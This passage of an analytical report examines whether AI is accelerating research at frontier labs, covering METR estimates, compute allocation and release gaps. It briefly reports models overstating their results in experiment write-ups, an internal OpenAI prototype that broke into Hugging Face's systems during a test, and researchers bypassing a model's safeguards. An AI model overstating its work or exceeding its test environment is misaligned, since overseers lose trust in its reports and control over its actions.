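3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The boost from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, so after several months it must be larger than it was at the start. Cotra's final guess is about tenfold.

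A tenfold boost in this sense helps more than giving every researcher nine extra colleagues, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

The result is sensitive to the second step. Ho and Whitfill's estimate gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. Research speed would then rise with the cube root of labor, and labor would have to become 8 to 27 times as productive, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anyone who finds such an extraordinary change in how researchers work hard to believe has some reason to doubt that AI caused a doubling.

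Taken at face value, the doubling is also evidence against a strong compute bottleneck. In the formula from the last section, with equal weights and σ at 0.5, unlimited labor could at most double research effort, and Cotra's first step already requires somewhat more than that. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) similarly concludes that strong versions of the bottleneck view no longer look tenable, but that a shortage of compute could still slow research later on. Davidson regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell how well it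 addresses Davidson's concern.

### What employees report

Some Anthropic employees report speed-ups much larger than twofold. In November 2025, heavy users at the company reported a median speed-up of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, reposted these figures and expressed doubts about them. The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used came from a 2026 survey about Mythos Preview. By October 2026, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work.

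Cotra notes that twelve is surprisingly close to the tenfold boost derived from METR's estimate. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the derivation could just as easily have produced five or twenty.

There are good reasons to distrust such reports. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and in an early 2025 METR trial where software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without, the tools made tasks take 19 percent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). In a later attempt to update the result, METR (2026) thought developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but it could not say by how much. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part and on what tasks, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

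In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model, Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of automating research, but largely on the basis of other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. The AI safety group Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, wanted to know what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it.

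The skeptics were right about the surveys, but some of them underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Lifland and colleagues were also surprised. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that, before 2029, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. After METR's assessment, the whole group forecast that this would probably happen in 2027.

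### Why code is a poor measure of research

Companies publish figures about code because it is easy to count. In mid-2026 Anthropic released a report on AI's part in its own development. According to Winsome Marketing's summary, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Headlines about the report differed on Claude's share. The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and The Decoder published *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. By the third quarter, according to an Anthropic securities filing that Infobae covered in October, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

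Anthropic's daily output of code appears to have grown more than fivefold within a few months, but nobody thinks its research sped up by that much.

Part of the explanation is that other steps become the bottleneck. The Next Web reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. A high share of AI-written code is also a poor measure of time saved. If AI writes the easiest 90 percent of the lines, engineers may still spend most of the day on the remaining 10 percent and on deciding what to build.

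More code can also mean that people are writing code they would once have skipped. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR covers the extreme case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, making it instantaneous would only double the time available for everything else. People could then complete at most twice as many projects, which would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase shows that the proportions have changed. For example, researchers may be testing many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

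A rough calculation shows how a huge increase in code can produce only a moderate increase in progress. Suppose that coding and other work each took half of researchers' time, and that each can partly replace the other (σ = 1). A 45-fold increase in code then makes research labor 6.7 times as productive. If labor and experiments have equal weight, software progress becomes 2.6 times as fast. If software supplies two-thirds of overall progress and training compute grows at its old rate, models improve 2.1 times as fast. The assumptions are only convenient guesses, so the close match with METR's estimate is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how each step reduces the speed-up.

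OpenAI's figures on agent workdays and daily model use, given in the first section, have a similar weakness. They measure how much the staff use AI, and would be the same even if the agents had barely affected the date of the next model.

### Work led by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to capturing research itself. It estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading work involves more than writing code, so this measure is harder to inflate with large amounts of unimportant code.

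The main weakness of these ratings is that they come from Anthropic's own models. A model that wrongly credits an agent with a project's important decisions will raise the score, and it may overlook the same important decisions that the agent did. Comparing the ratings with those of people who know the projects would help, especially when it is unclear whether the agent assisted or led.

The index also cannot be converted directly into a speed-up. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and did nothing for the rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if the tasks Claude leads were not bottlenecks.

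Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The rise since February may slow, however, because a company will naturally hand over the easiest work first. The next quarter of the work may therefore take longer to automate than the first.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

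The strongest contrary evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026, the company said it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, Decrypt reported. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

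A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to take a different view. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses "recursive self-improvement" in its weaker sense, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

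The two statements may be compatible. Improvements tend to get harder to find, so AI could be supplying the extra research effort that a lab needs to stay on a steady trend. The lab would then see no acceleration, even though its progress would have slowed without AI. A company can also release models more often without making faster progress, by dividing the same improvement among more models. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than the October report, which rested on measurements.

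Google DeepMind's finding is harder to reconcile with METR's. Anthropic may have handed over more of its research to AI, or have models better suited to it. The companies also used different indexes, and METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend. A doubling at one company is not yet evidence that the whole industry has accelerated.

### From well-specified tasks to open-ended research

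METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. News reports often dropped this qualification. For instance, the main finding in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) is simply that Anthropic develops its AI about twice as quickly as a year ago.

The qualification concerns what the models can do, not the research that produced them. Anthropic's researchers had to choose which ideas to pursue, interpret ambiguous results and wait for training runs before they had models that could earn those benchmark scores. So if the doubling is real, the whole research process sped up, including its open-ended parts. But the models did not necessarily improve at open-ended work at twice the old rate.

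According to Winsome Marketing's summary of a mid-2026 report, Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a research optimization task where a skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach about fourfold. An agent can measure every attempt at a task like this and keep whatever runs faster.

In an experiment published in October 2026, Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had no prior exposure to the human method, achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain, respectively, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior exposure to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence about invention. The overstated write-ups are a problem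 for a company that wants to automate research, because a person has to check the work, and checking is already slow.

Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude carried out an open-ended AI safety project by itself, from proposing hypotheses to running the experiments. One completed project shows that this is possible, but not how often it works or how good the results usually are. METR concluded that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

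The finding that applies best to open-ended research is that ideas now take less effort to try. Almost every open-ended project contains well-specified pieces, such as implementing a method or fixing a bug, and researchers who finish these faster can test ideas they would once have dropped. The 52-fold result does not apply, since most research has no single number to optimize, and the employees' estimates of their own speed do not apply either. The benchmark trend applies in part, but it is becoming less informative as models approach the top scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI research abilities of models already on sale are also rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

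## How computing power is divided between research and customers

Developers mostly rent their chips under long contracts, so at any moment each has a roughly fixed stock to divide between research and customers. The strong version of the internal-use scenario requires nearly all of that stock to go to research, while the weaker versions leave a substantial share for customers.

### The condition for the best split

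Suppose a developer has C chip-hours in some period and uses a share s of them for research. It sells the remaining (1 − s)C to customers in the form of answers. Let V be what the research is worth to the company, and R the revenue from customers after any costs of serving them other than chips. The developer wants the s that makes

V(sC) + R((1 − s)C)

as large as possible. The cost of the chips does not appear because the company pays for all of them either way. At the best split,

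V′(sC) = R′((1 − s)C)

where V′ and R′ are what one more chip-hour would add in each use. If the last hour of research is worth $6 and the last hour of customer use brings in $4, moving an hour to research gains the company $2. It should keep moving hours until the two values are equal. If research is still worth more when customers have nothing left, the best s is 1 and the company sells nothing.

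A company can read R from its accounts, but it mostly has to guess V, which depends on later sales and the value of staying ahead of competitors. Two companies with the same chips and customers could therefore divide their computing power very differently.

A simple example shows what moves s. Let V = v√(L × sC), where L is the productivity of the researchers, and let customers pay a fixed price p per chip-hour. The condition then gives

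sC = v²L / (4p²)

The best amount of research compute is proportional to the researchers' productivity and falls with the square of the price. It doesn't depend on C, so a developer that loses chips reduces its customers' compute by the full amount of the loss. The numbers below are invented, with v set at 48 and chip-hours in millions.

| Situation | Research | Customers | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chip-hours, price $4 | 36 | 64 | 36% |
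| Researchers become twice as productive | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Price rises to $5 | 23 | 77 | 23% |
| Chip-hours fall to 60, price stays at $4 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| Chip-hours fall to 60, price rises to $5 | 23 | 37 | 38% |
| Chip-hours fall to 60, contracts promise customers 50 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

When the researchers become twice as productive, revenue falls from $256 million to $112 million, although demand has not changed. At 2.8 times their original productivity, the formula allocates every chip to research. A real developer would probably keep some chips for customers, because the last customers to lose access would be willing to pay far more than $4.

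A chip shortage can raise or lower the share of a developer's computing power that goes to research. If only that developer is short of chips, research takes a larger share of what is left. If the whole industry is short, customers bid up the price, and research's share ends up close to where it started. Contracts with customers can sharply reduce the computing power left for research.

Over time the developer can rent more chips, and it should do so until the last chip adds only as much value as it costs. If its researchers become more productive, it can therefore rent more chips for them without taking any from customers. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive through AI has a strong incentive to increase research compute in proportion. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which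 software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the productivity of labor, progress becomes 46 percent faster. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast as it was originally.

On this basis, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while METR guessed 80 percent. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments also use compute. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause, since Anthropic may have bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive.

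Managers may follow a standing rule instead of deciding the split each week. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in an interview that the company reserves a minimum amount of computing power for building new models and "will not go below" it, even if that inconveniences customers. The quotation comes from Podcast Digest's summary, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, so the wording may not be exact. A fixed minimum makes sense if the company worries that visible customer demand would otherwise always take priority over research, whose value is uncertain.

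### OpenAI's split in 2024

The best-documented split is for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on research compute and about $2 billion on serving compute, which puts s, the research share, at a little under three-quarters. The estimate is dated, since OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than seven times as large as in 2024.

The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost the accounts spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, so that OpenAI had actually spent $2 billion on research compute. The assumption makes little difference to s, which would be 69 percent with no adjustment and 77 percent with three years.

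A larger omission is the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks this may have been smaller than OpenAI's own serving compute. Even if the two were equal, research would still have taken about 58 percent of the total.

Only about a tenth of the research spending, or roughly $500 million, went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of $400 million to $500 million. The other nine-tenths went to experiments, data generation, basic research and unreleased models.

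Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether this was true only of OpenAI. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the number of calculations used to train each company's released models, converted it to dollars at plausible rental prices, and compared the result with spending from about three months earlier.

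| Developer | Annual research compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

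Companies behind the frontier should be able to skip many failed experiments by copying what worked elsewhere, and so spend relatively more on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu draw no conclusion because the data cover only three companies and the error ranges are wide. If the prediction is right, leading developers have a reason to keep their methods secret, since a rival that learns which ideas work can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost.

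The low share of final runs also means that outsiders who judge a developer's effort by its released models see perhaps a tenth of its research spending. A company could train several unreleased models without its total spending looking unusual.

### The split in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's research share then fell to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Of the $16.3 billion the company spent on compute that year, around $8 billion went to research and a similar amount to serving customers. Spending on customers had grown more than fourfold in a year, and spending on research by about 60 percent.

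| Developer and period | Compute spending | Research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | More than half | Less than half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | More than half | Less than a third |

The two companies' figures are not quite comparable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but before 2026 OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. Including those chips might raise OpenAI's total for 2025 by 25 percent and lower the research share to 40 percent. But OpenAI probably couldn't have moved them to research, so the lower share reflects its own choice less well than the higher one.

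Anthropic's 2026 figures come from the filing for its planned IPO. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the compute bill went to research and development, and that Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the exact total and revenue of $16.3 billion for the same six months. Anthropic therefore earned more than $5 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute for customers.

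If Anthropic could have sold more compute at close to that rate, its choice to keep most chips in research implies that it valued the last dollar it spent on research compute at several dollars too. This inference is loose because $5 is an average, so the next customer might have paid much less, and because some of the revenue goes to the cloud companies. Still, a company that cared mainly about this year's sales would have looked for ways to move chips to customers.

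The evidence fits the middle version of the scenario better than the strong one. Neither company has left its customers with very little computing power, and OpenAI shifted a larger share of its computing power to customers just as its models were becoming more useful for research. Anthropic, however, has kept research ahead of customers in dividing its computing power, despite extraordinary demand.

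Neither company has had to divide a fixed number of chips between research and customers for long. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. With growth this fast, a developer can cut research's share of its chips and still give its researchers more chips than before.

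Chips have nevertheless been scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent over the year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one data center and part of another from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. Besides using its chips for research and customers, xAI could rent them to a company that valued them more. A developer with weaker models may do better by renting out its chips, which then add to another company's research.

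### Running finished models inside the company

Most of these estimates group all computing power not used to serve customers into one category. The internal-use scenario mainly concerns the part that runs finished models for the developer's own staff and research agents. The rest goes to experiments and training, which developers would need even if AI gave them no help.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes categories that would show the difference: serving customers, internal inference, other research, idle chips, and running the classifiers that detect misuse. Internal inference means running models for the company's own purposes, including coding agents and tests of new models. It also includes the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the ones that succeed.

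Those practice attempts are hard to classify. Dean and Larsen count them as internal inference, while Denain and Wu count the same kind of work as part of a final training run if it produces a released model. Some customer use also contributes to research, because developers can train on the conversations. Lifland (2026) observes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that one developer could do its research with models that another developer sells, in which case the seller would record the research as ordinary customer use.

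Anthropic has published the most direct figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced compute allocation as one of three measures of progress that the company wants developers to report. One reason it gave, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. By this measure, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute during July 13–20, and safety work used about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

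Both figures are shares of research compute, not total compute. If research took two-thirds of the total, as the spending figures for the first half of the year roughly suggest, AI-driven research used about 8 percent of Anthropic's total compute, or about a quarter as much as all its customers used.

What the 12 percent means depends on what counts as AI-driven. If it includes experiments that agents started, running the agents themselves took less than 12 percent. Total internal use of AI was higher than 12 percent if the figure leaves out the coding assistants that employees use for their own projects. The figure also covers only one week, and the shares could change considerably when a large training run starts or ends.

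According to OpenAI, its median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day in August, or about $150,000 over a working year. Even a hypothetical 5,000 such researchers would use roughly $750 million of model time a year at customer prices, about 1.5 percent of the company's planned compute spending for 2026. The true share is probably higher, because the median doesn't reflect the usage of the few people who run enormous numbers of agents.

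The allocation condition also applies within research, where compute can run either the agents that devise experiments or the experiments themselves. If AI did all the research labor and Greenblatt's formula still held, progress would be fastest with 55 percent of research compute running agents and 45 percent running experiments. If experiments had the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated, a third would go to agents. Anthropic's 12 percent is well below both figures, as expected while people still do much of the work. A rise toward a third or a half would suggest that AI was taking over research labor, and would be visible even if the company released no new models.

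### What a developer would gain by selling nothing

These figures allow an estimate of how much the strong version would speed up software progress. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers in 2025 and given the chips they used to its researchers, research compute would have doubled. In Greenblatt's formula, with the same researchers, software progress would have become about 37 percent faster. Anthropic had less to gain in early 2026. If customers used a third of its compute and research used the rest, moving the customers' share to research would have made progress about 20 percent faster. Either company would have lost nearly all its revenue by doing this.

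The gain from additional research compute grows as AI takes over the labor. Once agents do all of it, additional chips supply both researchers and experiments, so doubling research compute doubles the pace of research instead of raising it by 37 percent, though duplicated effort would reduce that somewhat. Withholding models from customers therefore makes little sense for a developer whose researchers are mostly human. It could make more sense as AI does more of the research, which is also when outsiders most want to know what the company has. A company might withhold models earlier if it thought a lead of a few months would decide who wins.

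### The developers' share of the world's AI chips

A developer's chip supply limits how much computing power its research can use. Epoch AI estimates how many chips each of the five largest frontier developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
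| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6 million. By then manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, of which Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long buyers take to install them. The five developers therefore had between 38 and 51 percent of the computing power in operation, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18 to 24 percent. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. Their parent companies own about a third of the world's AI chips, but use many of them to recommend posts and advertisements, and Google rents out many more.

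If the five developers used half their chips for research, that research occupied roughly a fifth of the world's operating AI compute. If they stopped serving customers, they could at most double their research compute. Any further increase would require new chips or chips that other companies are using, and either would be hard to hide from cloud companies and chipmakers.

OpenAI and Anthropic could take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI considers a case in which they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. Meanwhile, research compute at the two companies could grow much faster than global chip sales. Afterwards it could grow no faster than the world's supply, unless investment in data centers rose to levels that Epoch AI thinks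 only a transformed economy could support.

To see how much growth could come from redistribution alone, suppose the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI chips and use half of them for research. If they took over every AI chip in the world and used them all for research, their research compute would grow tenfold. Under Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be only 2.8 times as fast with the same researchers, and up to ten times as fast with fully automated research.

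Better software gets around this limit, because it gets more out of the same chips without any change in chip sales or electricity use.

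## How long the strongest models are kept from the market

A developer can reserve plenty of chips for its customers and still sell them an older model than its own researchers use. The release gap is the time between a model's first substantial internal use and its general sale. The gap can also be measured in capability, as how far the company's best internal model is ahead of the best one on sale at the same time. If models start improving faster, the gap in capability can grow even as the gap in time shrinks.

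### Months and capability

Suppose a developer sells every model six months after its researchers start using it. At the usual pace, customers are six months of progress behind its researchers. If research becomes twice as fast and the delay stays at six months, customers are behind by what used to be a year of progress. To keep the capability gap the same, the company would have to cut the delay to three months. That may be hard, since safety testing and talks with regulators don't speed up just because research does.

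New models also arrive in steps, so faster development can reduce the share of time that customers have the best model, even if the delay before release stays the same. If a company finishes a model every six months and sells it three months later, its customers and researchers use the same model half the time. If it instead finishes one every three months, with the same delay, each model goes on sale the day its successor enters internal use, so customers never have the best one.

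The number of months a model is held back matters most for economic statistics, because it determines how late the model's revenue appears. Anyone who judges the state of AI from the products on sale needs to know how much more capable the unreleased models are.

### The dated cases

| Model | First substantial internal use | First outside access | General sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Unclear; training ended in August 2022 | Invited testers, then Microsoft's Bing in February 2023 | March 14, 2023 |
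| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | None; Fable 5 took its place |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Unclear | Selected customers, shortly before launch | June 9, 2026; offline June 12 to July 1 |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Unclear; by the start of August 2026 | September 3, 2026, for a limited set of organizations | September 2026, exact day unclear |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | Unclear; by October 6, 2026 | Unknown | Unreleased in October 2026 |

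OpenAI began selling GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model, and spent those months testing it and teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The delay probably did little for OpenAI's research, because models of that generation could not do much research work. In 2019, OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it did not know what effect a machine that wrote text on demand would have. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 the only model before Mythos that its developer at first did not release to the public at all.

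Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an early version went into internal use on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's systems, the company's first such review. Six weeks later, Anthropic offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and said it would not put the model on general sale.

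General customers got a similar model on June 9, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as Mythos 5, but more restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. General customers therefore waited 105 days, or about three and a half months, for the level of ability that Anthropic's staff had in February. If Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as in METR's main analysis, they improved as much during that wait as they would have in six to seven months at the old pace. With the 1.1 to 2.9 range from METR's other analyses, the equivalent is about four to ten months.

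This calculation assumes steady progress, but Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, so customers may have been further behind than it implies. However, the February version was not ready to sell, and Anthropic spent some of the 105 days finishing it.

Fable 5 stayed on sale for only three days. On June 12 the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what the report described, but it still trained a new filter. General access returned on July 1.

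The general release of Fable 5 closed only part of the gap. Filters send some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, mostly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also describes a filter on the use at the center of the internal-use scenario. It detects attempts to speed up frontier AI development, such as work on training infrastructure or the design of AI chips. Anthropic says the filter is narrow and should not affect most AI research. But a rival that asks Fable 5 for help with the core of its own training program gets Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's staff don't face this restriction.

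### What OpenAI had inside

The delay between Astra's first internal use and its release is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post from September 1, describes the delay in detail but gives no date for first internal use. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that by the beginning of August, an internal version had produced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science for roughly $2,000 in compute. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman also showed Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington before its release.

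OpenAI began selling Astra in September. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes the company's September 3 announcement, which promised access to a limited set of organizations that day and to paying users "over the coming days". The known part of the gap is a little over a month. The true gap must be longer, since OpenAI had to run the model and prepare a 249-page manuscript before announcing the results. The gap was long enough for Thibault Sottiaux's team to bring its plans forward by six months.

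OpenAI also had an "internal-only research prototype" that was "never intended for public release", according to the company's description, quoted by Gizmodo. The prototype was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest product. In July 2026, during a test that was supposed to stay inside the company, a combination of OpenAI models that included the prototype broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The prototype will never reach the market, but it no longer speeds up research either, because OpenAI has since deactivated it (Fortune, 2026).

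The mathematics model has the least certain dates. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz writes that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It is unclear how long OpenAI had been using the model by then, how much of that use was AI research, and whether any later product is based on it.

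OpenAI has publicly demonstrated internal models several times. In 2025 it announced that one had achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and promised a better public version within months, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a February run of another internal model on ten research problems. Outsiders can infer from each demonstration that the model was in use by that date and can do at least what was shown. The demonstrations bring in no direct revenue, so anyone tracking only sales would miss them.

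### Choice or side effect

During every delay, a developer's researchers have a model that its customers don't. The length of the delay alone can't show whether the company wanted that advantage. What the company does with its own research during that time is better evidence.

Fear of misuse was the stated reason for holding models back in the two best-documented cases. Anthropic attributes its decision to restrict Mythos Preview "largely" to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and adds that its formal safety policy did not require the restriction. It kept using the model itself. *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, a post with excerpts from the document, quotes the company as saying that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with less frequent human involvement than earlier models. The restriction therefore favored Anthropic's research. But in the month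 before Fable 5's launch, the company doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It would have had little reason to hurry if it had wanted an excuse to keep the model to itself.

OpenAI went further and slowed its own work. In August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, the point at which a model can attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It paused certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra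 for longer, and did not restart the main one until August 28. Those pauses took time away from research, so they are hard to explain as a way of favoring it.

METR had argued for this kind of restraint in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that thieves can still steal a model withheld from customers, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended. A developer that delays a sale over safety but lets its researchers use the model without limits has dealt with only some of the risk. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before any widespread internal use, so by that standard Anthropic's 24-hour review was a modest start.

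Testing causes some delay whatever the company's motives, and in 2026 the US government began to add to it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 reached the public on July 9, after a preview for "trusted partners" that the government had requested so it could assess the model. When Anthropic got Fable 5 back, it promised to give government partners earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. These measures aren't a choice to favor research, but they set something like a minimum delay. If research keeps getting faster, that delay will leave customers further behind the strongest models each year.

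A shortage of chips is a more ambiguous reason for keeping a model off the market. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5, so it included the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, planned to charge separately after that, and said it would return the model to subscriptions when capacity allowed. A company can usually deal with a shortage by raising the price or limiting use, without withholding the model. The company also partly causes the shortage itself, because it uses most of its compute for research and leaves the rest for customers.

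The fear that rivals will copy a model comes closest to the motive in the strong version of the scenario. Rivals can start distilling a model only once outsiders have access to it. If a rival needs four months to make a useful copy, selling the model four months late doubles the developer's head start over that rival. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy its models, and Fable 5 diverts requests that look like part of such an attempt. The better such filters work, the less developers need to withhold models to prevent copying. The stated reasons for holding back Mythos Preview and Astra were about hacking, not copying.

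The block on frontier AI development is deliberate and targets research. Anthropic says it worries that allowing this use would speed up developers with weaker safeguards. The block also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and nothing the company has done so far makes it possible to tell the two motives apart. Still, the filter withholds only one use of the model, so Anthropic keeps nearly all the revenue, whereas in the strong version a developer gives the revenue up.

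### Two forecasts of longer gaps

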